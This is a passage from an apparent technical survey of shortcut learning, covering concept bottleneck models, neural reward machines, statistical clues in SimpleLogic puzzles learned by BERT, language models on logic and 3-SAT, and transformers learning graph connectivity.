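Concept labels for all the training data are enough to identify the digits, but the model still gave wrong answers for most of the digit pairs missing from training. Its inference layer has separate weights for each pair, and no training example uses the weights for a 2 followed by a 7. The rule is therefore not identifiable from the training data. Even with both kinds of labels, the rule score of 69 varied by 27 points between runs.

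It is harder to explain why rule labels failed on their own. If one network reads both pictures and the rule is correct, a model that gets every odd-even pair right must also get every even-odd pair right, no matter how it misreads the digits. So either the layer did not fully learn the rule, or the extractor gave it mixtures of digits that the rule labels did not cover.

The remedies that need no labels helped little. On the full parity task, entropy, reconstruction and contrastive penalties, used separately or all together, did not improve the concepts or the rules beyond what concept labels achieved, although contrastive learning reduced collapse. Bortolotti and colleagues point to a concurrent proof by Goyal and colleagues that a concept bottleneck model variant with a sparsity penalty can recover the intended concepts.

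### Concept labels from pretrained models

Because people rarely have time to label concepts, several newer designs get the labels from a vision-language model trained on huge numbers of captioned images. One such model, CLIP, turns an image and a phrase such as "wearing a necktie" into two vectors, and the similarity between them serves as the concept's score. Another, Grounding DINO, detects the described object and marks its position with a box. Some designs train a new extractor to reproduce these scores or labels, while others use CLIP's scores directly. A linear layer then learns to predict the final label.

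*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared the concepts of three such designs with human annotations on three datasets. One measure was the probability that a picture with a concept scores higher for that concept than a picture without it. The vision-language models' concept labels could differ considerably from the human ones, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Accuracy on the final labels was not strongly correlated with concept quality, and in many cases the designs predicted the final labels correctly from poor concepts.

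One way this can happen is through leakage, where a concept carries information about the label that its name does not suggest. For example, a "necktie" score may respond to men's faces, with or without a necktie, and so help tell men from women. To detect leakage, Debole and colleagues take the concepts whose true values are least predictive of the label. They train one classifier on the true values and another on the predicted values. If the second does better, the predicted concepts contain information they should not.

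These models resemble joint reasoning shortcuts, since a learned rule predicts labels well from wrong concepts. But the formal definition requires a model to reach the maximum likelihood, and good label predictions don't show that it does. The concepts can also be wrong because the extractor learned from a vision-language model's incorrect concept labels, even if the task itself leaves no ambiguity.

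### Symbol hallucinations

A large pretrained model can also be prompted to extract symbols from the input, such as the size and colour of each object, without being trained on the task. A program then derives the answer from these symbols. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues call it "symbol hallucination" when a prompted model invents badly grounded symbols and still achieves high accuracy. They attribute the idea to Stein and colleagues and regard it as only an analogue of reasoning shortcuts, because the ambiguity does not come from a fixed set of rules.

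In the examples in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025), by Stein and colleagues, the invented symbols instead come from Scallop, a neuro-symbolic system that learned them by training. In one example, the task is to infer how two people in a family are related. The prompted model extracts the correct relationships, but its program cannot derive an answer from them. Scallop extracts wrong relationships but gets the right answer. In another example, Scallop labels a large blue sphere as small and still answers correctly.

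Scallop's errors are closer to reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because Scallop trains a network through a symbolic program using the final answers. But a few examples cannot show that training reached the maximum likelihood, and Stein and colleagues chose these examples from cases where the prompted model was wrong and Scallop was right. The theory does not yet cover prompted models.

### An agent that swaps the gem and the pickaxe

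In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions. Suppose it must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. The reward for reaching the door depends on what the agent has already collected, so the current image alone is not enough to predict it. A reward machine records this progress with an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each item the agent reaches can change the state, and the state determines the reward.

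*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) extended this to agents that see only images. A network assigns a probability to each symbol, such as "gem" or "lava", and the automaton keeps a probability for each state. The task allows the agent to collect the gem and the pickaxe in either order, so a network that swaps their labels still predicts every reward correctly.

This fits the strict definition well, with rewards in place of labels and sequences of images in place of single inputs. The automaton is fixed and correct, and only the symbols have the wrong meaning. Umili and colleagues also developed an algorithm that finds the shortcuts a task's specification allows. According to Marconato and colleagues, the algorithm is over a thousand times faster than checking every remapping, and it found extremely large numbers of shortcuts in commonly used tasks.

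Swaps like this do not reduce the agent's reward on the original task, because the agent still distinguishes all the items that matter, but they can make it fail on a new task. If the new task requires the gem first, the agent will fetch the pickaxe. Training on several tasks should help when their rules treat the items differently, just as a comparison ruled out some misreadings of digits in the addition example. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses neural reward machines to learn symbols for agents that must handle many tasks.

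In a later version, *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), the agent also has to learn the automaton, which brings back the ambiguity of joint shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues describe follow-up work that searches for shortcuts and uses them to remove symbols and states that the task does not need. The resulting automaton is smaller and easier to explain.

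## Statistical clues built into logic problems

A neuro-symbolic model can score perfectly with wrong concepts because its training labels do not determine which concepts it learns. Logic puzzles written in words don't have this ambiguity, because each puzzle includes its own facts and rules and every question has one correct answer. If every possible puzzle can occur in training, only a solution that is right on all of them reaches the best possible score. Networks trained on such puzzles can still learn to guess from a puzzle's size and shape, which are often enough to predict the answer.

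*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020) was the first paper to show that transformers can draw conclusions from rules written in English. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues investigated whether a network with near-perfect scores on this kind of task had learned the logic.

### SimpleLogic and forward chaining

Their puzzles belong to a family called SimpleLogic. Each has some facts about a person, some rules, and a query to prove. A small example is:

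- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is calm.
- Rules: If kind and calm, then wise. If wise, then happy. If happy and rich, then proud.
- Query: Is Alice happy?

Forward chaining solves any such puzzle. It finds every rule whose conditions are all known to be true, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the first round adds "wise" and the second adds "happy", so the answer is yes. If the query were "proud", the answer would be no, because nothing proves "rich".

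The depth of a provable query is the number of rounds it takes to reach it, so "happy" has depth 2. For an unprovable query, depth is how far a backward search from the query must go before every possible proof fails. SimpleLogic puzzles have between 5 and 30 adjectives, at most four times as many rules as adjectives, one to three conditions per rule, and a depth of at most 6. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their everyday meanings don't affect the answer.

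### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT model with $n$ layers can solve every SimpleLogic puzzle of depth up to $n - 2$. They did this by choosing the weights by hand so that each layer after the first carries out one round of forward chaining.

The first layer turns each rule into a vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot contains a code for the adjective and a truth value, which is 1 for a proved adjective and 0 otherwise. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. A fact becomes a rule with only dummy conditions.

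In the next layers, the attention step compares each condition's code with the codes of all the conclusions and copies the truth value from those that match. Attention always mixes in a little from other positions, so the copied value is approximate. It is at least 0.8 for a proved condition and at most 0.2 for an unproved one. The feed-forward network then combines the three values $a$, $b$ and $c$:

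$$10\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2.4)\big].$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If all three conditions are true, the sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If any condition is unproved, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. So the conclusion becomes true exactly when all three conditions are true, and the next layer can use it.

The standard BERT has 12 layers, which is enough for depth 10. When Zhang and colleagues programmed these weights, the network solved every puzzle up to that depth with only a small share of its parameters. Limited expressivity therefore cannot explain a failure on puzzles of depth 6.

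### Two ways to generate the same puzzles

Sampling uniformly from all SimpleLogic puzzles would give poor training data, because over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. Rule-Priority randomly chooses the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, then randomly fills them in and picks a query, and runs forward chaining to find the answer. Label-Priority first assigns each adjective a value of true or false, then draws random rules consistent with those values. For example, if "happy" is true and "proud" is false, it excludes the rule "if happy, then proud".

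Either method can produce every puzzle in the family. Zhang and colleagues used each method to generate 80,000 puzzles at every depth from 0 to 6, or 560,000 per dataset. They trained one BERT model on each dataset and a third on a mixture of the two. They also built a variant of Label-Priority whose puzzles tend to have more alternative proofs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
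|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-Priority variant | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Forward chaining would score 100% in every row. The model trained on Rule-Priority puzzles scored little better than chance on the deepest Label-Priority puzzles. Training on both kinds removed that gap, but a slight change to the sampling method produced another.

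### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

In the example puzzle, "proud" is unprovable, but adding the rule "if calm, then rich" would make it provable. No added rule can make a provable query unprovable, because SimpleLogic has no way to express that something is false. With the same adjectives and facts, extra rules can therefore only make a query more likely to be provable.

Zhang and colleagues define a statistical feature as a property that correlates with the answer without determining it. The number of rules in a puzzle is one example. Among Rule-Priority puzzles, 49.9% of queries were provable when there were 38 rules, compared with 92.7% when there were 80. Queries are also more likely to be provable when a puzzle has more facts. They are less likely to be provable when the rules are longer, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one.

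The ink marks in the skin-lesion images came from doctors' habits, and more careful data collection could have avoided them. The link between rules and provability follows from logic, so it should appear in any set of puzzles unless someone designs the set to remove it. Zhang and colleagues found it in Rule-Priority, Label-Priority and uniformly sampled puzzles. Its exact form differed between the three, so a model that relies on it in one dataset will misjudge puzzles from another.

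### Removing one clue, then several

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of Rule-Priority. Half of the queries were provable for every number of rules up to 80, a range that covers 90% of the puzzles. At depth 6, the model trained on ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles scored 95.5% on ordinary puzzles but only 88.3% on balanced ones. Training on balanced puzzles raised accuracy on Label-Priority from 57.3% to 68.1%, and even raised accuracy on ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles, to 97.0%.

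Zhang and colleagues argue that the drop to 88.3% can only mean that the model was using the number of rules. This is a little too strong, because the balanced puzzles also seem to be harder. Even the model trained on balanced puzzles scored 2.6 points lower on them (94.4%) than on ordinary ones. But the other model's score dropped by 7.2 points, so extra difficulty probably explains only part of that drop.

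Balancing works by discarding puzzles, which becomes expensive when a clue is strong. Suppose a share $p$ of the puzzles with some property are provable, with $p$ above one half. Keeping equal numbers of both kinds leaves only a fraction $2(1-p)$ of these puzzles, so the designer must generate

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many to end up with the original number. Clues are stronger in combination, so the cost rises quickly:

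| Puzzles with | Provable | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| Also an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| Also 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures are minimums, since each row covers only one combination of values and others may be more lopsided. Balancing just the number of rules, up to 80, required generating 5.6 million puzzles. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such statistical clues is infeasible, partly because nobody can list them all.

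### An imitation or an imperfect procedure?

On Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 6, BERT answered 4.5% of the test queries incorrectly, while forward chaining makes no errors. BERT's solution is therefore less accurate than the intended one even on its own training distribution, unlike the solution that swaps pedestrians and red lights.

BERT's pattern of errors, together with the balancing experiment, is good evidence that clues influenced its answers. An imperfect score alone would not show this, because a network that ran forward chaining with occasional slips would also fall short of 100%. But such slips should accumulate over the steps of a proof, so accuracy should fall with depth. On Rule-Priority puzzles, the model trained on Label-Priority was instead more accurate at depth 6 (69.2%) than at depth 2 (53.0%).

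The model trained on Rule-Priority is harder to interpret. It solved at least 96% of Label-Priority puzzles at every depth up to 3, but its accuracy collapsed on deeper ones. It may have learned to carry out a few steps correctly and to rely on statistical clues for longer proofs. Zhang and colleagues are right that it did not learn the full procedure, but the experiment does not show that it learned none of it.

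Even if the training distribution covers every puzzle, the training examples may omit the cases that distinguish the intended solution from a shortcut. Without those cases, no learner can tell which solution produced the labels. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) consider two solutions that disagree on a fraction $q$ of the training distribution. They prove that with fewer than $1/(2q)$ examples, any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify at least one of the two. For example, "greater than" and "at least as great as" differ only when two numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million pairs of random 20-bit numbers.

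With 560,000 examples, this limit applies only to solutions that disagree on fewer than about one puzzle in a million. BERT failed on about one in 22 SimpleLogic puzzles at depth 6, so the data contained plenty of evidence against its solution, but training did not make full use of it.

Training can even destroy a correct solution. György and colleagues report an experiment by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, who gave a transformer weights that solved a logic task exactly. After he trained it on examples of that task, it no longer solved the task exactly. György and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, which is above zero even when every answer is right, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. A loss that counted only wrong answers would not have changed them, but such a loss is known to be hard to optimise.

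### Repeating the experiment

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the BERT experiment and found the same pattern. Their model trained on Rule-Priority scored 95.9% at depth 6 on Rule-Priority puzzles and 50.0% on Label-Priority puzzles. Training on balanced puzzles raised the Label-Priority score to 57.2%. When the model was trained on Label-Priority and tested on Rule-Priority, accuracy was again lower at middle depths (60.2% at depth 3) than at depth 6 (69.9%).

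A related drawback of random sampling is that it produces mostly easy problems. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) reports that models trained on random problems show a gap of about 25 points on hard ones. Models trained on problems with proofs of at least 22 steps generalised well to proofs of at least 42.

In the closest recent study, *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), Vompa and Tammet found another clue that the original method of balancing depth had left in place. That method measures depth for unprovable queries by searching backwards. In most puzzles with unprovable queries, forward chaining runs out of new conclusions after only a few rounds, so if it continues for many rounds, the query is probably provable. They removed this clue by balancing the number of forward rounds instead.

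Vompa and Tammet also found an easier way to weaken several clues at once, by editing puzzles instead of discarding them. To make a provable query unprovable, they remove rules or facts until the proof breaks, then add others that keep the puzzle about as complex as before. To make an unprovable query provable, they add one rule that completes a proof and delete another rule with the same conclusion. Each edited puzzle is nearly identical to the original but has the opposite answer. In the combined data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.277 to 0.019, and the correlation between the number of times the query word appears and the answer fell from 0.431 to 0.078. This weakens the claim that removing clues jointly is infeasible, although they acknowledge that more complex clues remain.

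Weakening the clues did not by itself make the networks learn the procedure. Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer transformers on Rule-Priority puzzles and tested their direct answers on Label-Priority. Training the networks to write out the steps of forward chaining as an additional, separate task improved these direct answers by 18.9 points on average. Letting each word of the puzzle attend to all the others, instead of only the earlier ones, added 8.4 points. The matched pairs added 7.1 points for networks that also learned to write out steps, but made no clear difference for the others (−0.6 points, with an uncertainty of 7.8). Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that depends entirely on clues may have nothing to learn from once they are gone.

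With all three changes, an eight-layer network still scored about 95% on Rule-Priority and only 62% on Label-Priority at depth 6. The gap closed when Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers to as many as 128. At depths seen in training, direct answers on Label-Priority were then as accurate as answers with written-out steps. So a network trained only on Rule-Priority puzzles can learn something that carries over to Label-Priority, but it took far more layers than the hand-built solution needs, and they cannot fully explain why. They also made the task easier by marking each word as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

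### Does training on proofs remove the clues?

Training a network to write a proof before answering does not necessarily stop it from relying on statistical clues. Enström and colleagues trained BART, a text-generating transformer similar in size to BERT, to do this. When trained on Rule-Priority, BART averaged 75.2% on Label-Priority, compared with 84.7% for BERT without proofs. A BART trained on Label-Priority answered "false" too often on deep puzzles, apparently because false answers were more common at greater depths in its training data.

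In their other model, BART chose only the next rule to apply. An ordinary program then checked the choice, added the conclusion to the facts and returned the updated puzzle. This system scored above 99.8% on every combination of training and test data. The number of rules matters much less here because it does not indicate which rule applies next. In most of the remaining errors, BART produced a rule that was not in the puzzle. It once wrote "courageous" where the rule said "fearless", probably because of its earlier training on ordinary English.

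György and colleagues got much better results with whole proofs and no checking program. They trained a ten-layer transformer on Rule-Priority puzzles with forward-chaining proofs that restated all the known facts after each step. It scored 100% on Rule-Priority and 99.9% on Label-Priority, or about two errors in 2,048 puzzles. Their puzzles were smaller, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, and the network trained on a constant supply of new ones. Any of these differences could explain why their model succeeded and the whole-proof BART failed.

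Even a network that writes nearly perfect proofs may depend on the words it trained on. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained similar transformers on forward-chaining proofs and then replaced the adjectives with symbols that had never appeared in training. Forward chaining works the same way whatever the symbols are, but the standard transformer left the new symbols out of its proofs or wrote familiar words instead, because it had learned never to write them.

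The network also lost the ability to tell the new symbols apart. Each symbol has its own vector of weights, and training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. For two symbols that never occur, Lazić and colleagues prove that each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between their vectors by at most

$$1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, $\eta$ is the step size, $r$ limits the size of the network's internal vectors, and $p$ is the highest probability the network gives to either symbol. As the network learns not to write these symbols, $p$ approaches zero, the factor drops below 1 and the two vectors converge.

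Keeping the symbol vectors fixed at their random starting values or resetting them every 100 steps prevented this. These changes, combined with a wider range of training symbols and an extra attention mechanism for copying, let the networks handle unseen symbols. The failure therefore came at least partly from how the networks represented the symbols rather than how they applied the rules.

### Larger models

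The BERT experiments used a small network that answers in a single pass, so they do not show what larger models learn. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that large models sometimes looked for quick ways to eliminate options in logic tasks, but these worked only on small problems. The models did best when the variables were single letters and worst when they were random 20-character strings.

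Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 3-SAT problems in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*. Each problem is a list of clauses with three conditions each, and the solver must set every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one condition satisfied. Random 3-SAT problems are hardest at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where roughly half have a solution. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell to about 10% accuracy near this ratio. DeepSeek R1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before answering, did better on these hard problems than the other models did on easy ones.

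Hazra and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that these models relied on statistical shortcuts that hard problems lack. But hard problems also require more search, which gives a solver more chances to make a mistake. The models other than DeepSeek R1 also did better on problems with more solutions, as we would expect from guessing, and this is stronger evidence than the drop. DeepSeek R1's accuracy did not depend on the number of solutions, and it was nearly perfect on Horn-SAT, the class of problems that includes SimpleLogic.

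*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) tested models on puzzles derived from SimpleLogic, with depths up to 11. One version used English adjectives and the other replaced them with random characters, so "Batman is kind" might become "Batman is a#d}". The large models were not trained on the puzzles, but the small ones were trained on 40,000 English puzzles of depth 7 or less.

| Model | English | Random characters |
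|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 65% |
| Flan-T5, trained | 76% | 54% |
| BART, trained | 74% | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 73% | 53% |
| BERT, trained | 71% | 61% |

The small models' scores may overstate what they learned. Roy and colleagues also measured how often a model ranks a provable query above an unprovable one. On the English puzzles, the trained Qwen3 did so half the time, no better than chance, so much of its 73% may come from giving the more common answer. Claude Opus 4.1's drop of 28 points shows that its method depended on the words, whereas forward chaining does not.

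GPT-5's result is hard to explain by clues alone. Even the strongest combination of clues that Zhang and colleagues measured leaves almost 1% of queries unprovable, so a model that relied on it would make some errors in 7,200 puzzles. But Roy and colleagues did not compare Rule-Priority with Label-Priority. GPT-5 also reasons at length before answering, so its score is not evidence about networks that must answer in a single pass.

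## Training examples too hard for the network

The BERT models in the logic experiments had enough layers for every puzzle they trained on. When a network has too few layers for some of its training examples, the intended procedure fails on those examples, and a heuristic that guesses the answers may lower the training loss. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, analysed this case for a simple graph problem. They derived which examples push a network towards an algorithm and which towards a heuristic, then used the result to choose better training data.

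### Paths and matrix powers

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. Graph connectivity is the task of deciding, for every pair of nodes, whether a path of edges leads from one to the other. The input is the adjacency matrix $A$, a table with a row and a column for each node. An entry is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes or if they are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that edges join node 1 to node 2 and node 2 to node 3, while node 4 has no edges. Then

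$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2&1&0\\2&3&2&0\\1&2&2&0\\0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $A^2$ count walks of two steps, where each step either follows an edge or stays in place. One such walk leads from node 1 to node 3, so the entry for that pair rises from 0 to 1. No walk leads from node 4 to another node, so those entries are 0 in every power. In general, an entry of $A^k$ is above zero if the shortest path between the two nodes has at most $k$ edges, and zero otherwise. A network that computes a high enough power can therefore solve the task on any graph.

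### Near perfect on random graphs, near zero on chains

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs, each with 20 nodes and a 0.08 probability of an edge between any two nodes. They counted a graph as correct only if the network classified every pair of nodes correctly. Accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs, but close to zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes and on graphs made of two separate cliques (groups in which every two nodes share an edge). Tuning the training settings and adding layers did not help.

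Random sampling produces a graph of two ten-node chains only about three times in a billion, so tests on random graphs barely measure performance on chains. A network that computed powers of $A$ would still solve them, because the ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart and two layers can cover nine edges.

### Why each layer triples the reach

The theory concerns a simplified network, the Disentangled Transformer, which has attention steps but no feed-forward networks. Each layer appends its result to a node's vector instead of adding it to the existing values. Each node's vector initially lists the node itself and its neighbours.

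In a chain 1–2–3–4, node 1 starts with the list {1, 2} and node 3 with {2, 3, 4}. The lists overlap at node 2, so attention gives node 1 a positive score for node 3. Node 1 then copies node 3's list, which includes node 4. One layer has extended its reach from one edge to three. If the lists already reach $m$ edges, the next layer computes, up to a positive constant,

$$A^m \cdot A^m \cdot A^m = A^{3m}.$$

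The first two factors find nodes with overlapping lists, which can be up to $2m$ edges away, and the third adds everything within $m$ edges of those nodes. Two layers therefore reach 9 edges and three layers reach 27.

Ye and colleagues proved that with suitable weights, $L$ layers solve every graph in which no two connected nodes are more than $3^L$ edges apart. They also proved that no choice of non-negative weights can guarantee this for a distance of $3^L + 1$, if the graphs have enough nodes. The second proof has two cases. If a network ever links two separate parts of a graph, one can keep the few edges that cause the error and join the unused nodes into a long chain, which gives a graph with a distance of $3^L + 1$ that the network gets wrong. If a network never makes this error, information can spread only through overlapping lists, so its reach at most triples per layer and it misses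 the most distant pair.

In experiments, two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. Standard two-layer transformers also had a limit of 9. Earlier theory, summarised in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), had found that the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of the graph's size. An exact limit is more useful here because it identifies which training examples are beyond the network's capacity.

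### An algorithm and a degree count in the same weights

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so renumbering them should renumber the answers and change nothing else. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer respects this symmetry and has non-negative weights, its attention weights consist of blocks of the form $aI + bJ$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a matrix of ones. For a block $X$ of the nodes' vectors, the attention scores then split into two parts:

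$$X(aI + bJ)X^\top = a\,XX^\top + b\,ss^\top,$$

where $s$ contains the sum of each row of $X$. The first part is the algorithmic channel, which multiplies adjacency matrices. The second is the heuristic channel. When $X$ is $A$, each row sum is the node's degree, meaning its number of edges (plus one here for the node itself), so this channel scores a pair by multiplying the two degrees.

This can work well. In the four-node example, the degrees are 2, 3, 2 and 1. The products are 6, 6 and 4 for the three connected pairs and 2, 3 and 2 for the pairs that include node 4, so a cut-off between 3 and 4 classifies every pair correctly. But if the only edges are 1–2 and 3–4, every node has degree 2 and every product is 4, so the products can't distinguish connected pairs from separate ones. Two cliques cause the same problem on a larger scale. In a random graph, by contrast, two nodes with many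 edges probably both belong to the largest connected part.

### What the gradient rewards

With non-negative weights, the heuristic channel can only raise a pair's score. Let $p$ be the network's predicted probability that a pair is connected. In the loss function that Ye and colleagues analyse, raising the score of an unconnected pair increases the loss at a constant rate $\alpha$. Raising the score of a connected pair reduces the loss at the rate $\alpha(1-p)/p$, which is $99\alpha$ when $p$ is 1%, $\alpha$ when it is 50%, and about $0.01\alpha$ when it is 99%.

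Now let $D_{ij}$ be the amount by which a small increase in the heuristic weights raises the score of nodes $i$ and $j$. The loss then changes at the rate

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{separate}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\, D_{ij}\Big].$$

If this is positive, gradient descent weakens the heuristic channel, and if it is negative, gradient descent strengthens it.

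Early in training, $p$ is low even for easy connected pairs, so both channels grow. In a one-layer network, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. The algorithmic channel then makes $p$ high for connected pairs within the network's capacity, and the reward from those pairs fades. The penalty from separate pairs remains, so the heuristic channel shrinks if the data contain no connected pairs beyond that capacity.

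The algorithmic channel gives no score to a connected pair beyond capacity, however long training lasts. The pair's $p$ stays low and its reward stays high until the heuristic channel raises its score. If $D_{ij}$ is the same for all pairs, one connected pair with a $p$ of 1% outweighs 98 separate pairs. Large connected graphs push the network most strongly toward the heuristic because they have no separate pairs to penalise it.

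Here, unlike in the logic puzzles, a network that runs the algorithm as far as its layers allow can have a higher training loss than one that also counts degrees. In that case, a better optimiser would not remove the degree-counting heuristic.

Under the formal theorem, the heuristic weights are zero wherever training settles, provided that the penalties outweigh the rewards at that point. This balance depends on the network's final predictions as well as the data, so the theorem does not give a fixed limit on the number of hard graphs.

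### Removing the graphs that are too hard

The remedy is to train only on graphs within capacity. Ye and colleagues first tried this on a simplified one-layer network, which has a capacity of 3, using 4,096 graphs with eight nodes. They measured each channel's share of the total squared weight. The network learned a mixture of the two channels from unrestricted data, but the algorithmic channel's share rose to nearly 100% when the data was restricted.

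The network did best when training graphs had distances of at most 3, so it needs examples at the edge of its capacity. With a limit of 2, it solved short chains but failed on longer ones that were still within its capacity. With a limit of 4, it struggled on both. It also tolerated a small proportion of harder graphs, and kept perfect accuracy on pairs of chains as long as the algorithmic share stayed above roughly 90%.

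The same remedy worked on standard two-layer transformers. After training on 20-node random graphs with no distance above 9, they generalised to the separate chains and cliques on which the earlier networks had failed. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because the restricted data still contain almost no pairs of ten-node chains. Ye and colleagues conclude that these transformers learned the exact algorithm. Success on two unusual kinds of graph is good evidence against degree counting, but the evidence for the simplified networks is stronger because their weights show which channel they use.

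Restricting the training data does not enable a network to detect longer paths. A two-layer simplified network that has learned only the algorithm will wrongly classify two nodes 12 edges apart as disconnected. It may therefore do slightly worse on unrestricted random graphs than a network that uses the heuristic, though its errors are easier to predict.

The proofs make several assumptions that ordinary training does not. The weights must be non-negative, and every layer must respect the symmetry between nodes. Attention uses no softmax, the usual conversion of scores into proportions, and the gradient analysis averages over all possible graphs instead of a finite sample. Some of these assumptions seem harmless. The experiments did not force the weights to be non-negative or symmetric, but the trained weights still came close to the predicted form, and the networks had the predicted capacity.

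A bigger practical obstacle is that the designer must know the network's capacity and each example's difficulty before training. For connectivity, a short program can measure all the distances, but that program already solves the task. Few reasoning tasks have a known capacity limit like $3^L$.

### Reusing one layer

Another way to deal with hard examples is to let the network take more steps. A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so a user can train it with a few loops and run more on harder graphs. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified version trained on connectivity learns a similar compromise between an algorithm and a guess.

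Each loop again triples the reach. The trained layer also mixes in a uniform matrix that links all nodes equally. If training uses $K$ loops, the weight on the graph's actual structure after those loops is

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \delta_K}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average number of separate parts in a training graph, minus one, and $\delta_K$ is the error that would remain after $K$ loops of the pure algorithm. If the algorithm left no error, the weight would be 1. With $\kappa = 4$ and $\delta_K = 1$, it is 0.8. Each extra loop roughly cubes the weight, so it falls to about 0.5 after one and 0.13 after two.

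Extra loops help at first because they let the layer reach more distant nodes, but eventually they create false connections. Yang and colleagues trained a layer with three loops on chains of four nodes. With six loops, it correctly solved chains of 16 nodes, but it missed connections with too few loops and produced false ones with too many.

Training with more loops makes $\delta_K$ smaller and widens the range of loop counts that work, but it can also make training stall. Given the same computing budget and starting point, networks with up to four loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight barely improved.

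### When hard examples are too rare

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found the opposite problem with random graphs. In their task, edges have a direction and never form a cycle. Given a start node and a goal node, the network must predict the next node on a path between them. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the network must search ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

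Most random graphs have a lookahead of only 1 or 2. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million problems built from such graphs did badly even at a lookahead of 5, although its training data included examples of that lookahead. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple heuristics did not help. A network trained on this set was nearly perfect on all their test distributions.

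To find out how the network worked, researchers changed individual attention weights and inputs and traced the effect on the answer. In almost all the examples they checked, they found a procedure similar to matrix powering. Each node stores the set of nodes it can reach, and each layer merges this set with the set stored by a node at its edge. The sets can therefore double in size at every layer.

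Sets of nodes that double in size at each of six layers can reach 64 nodes, more than enough for these graphs. But a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 solved lookaheads of 13 and 14 and none longer. Its merges were often smaller than possible, and its training data didn't require larger ones. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that networks need examples at the edge of their capacity.

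When Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks to search graphs, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew, even though eight layers were enough for the search. Larger networks did not reliably learn from fewer examples. Writing out the search step by step reduced the number of layers required, but learning still became harder on larger graphs. The researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search. Their networks were small and trained from scratch, though, and they accept that much larger ones might behave differently.

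### Procedures that gradient descent provably learns

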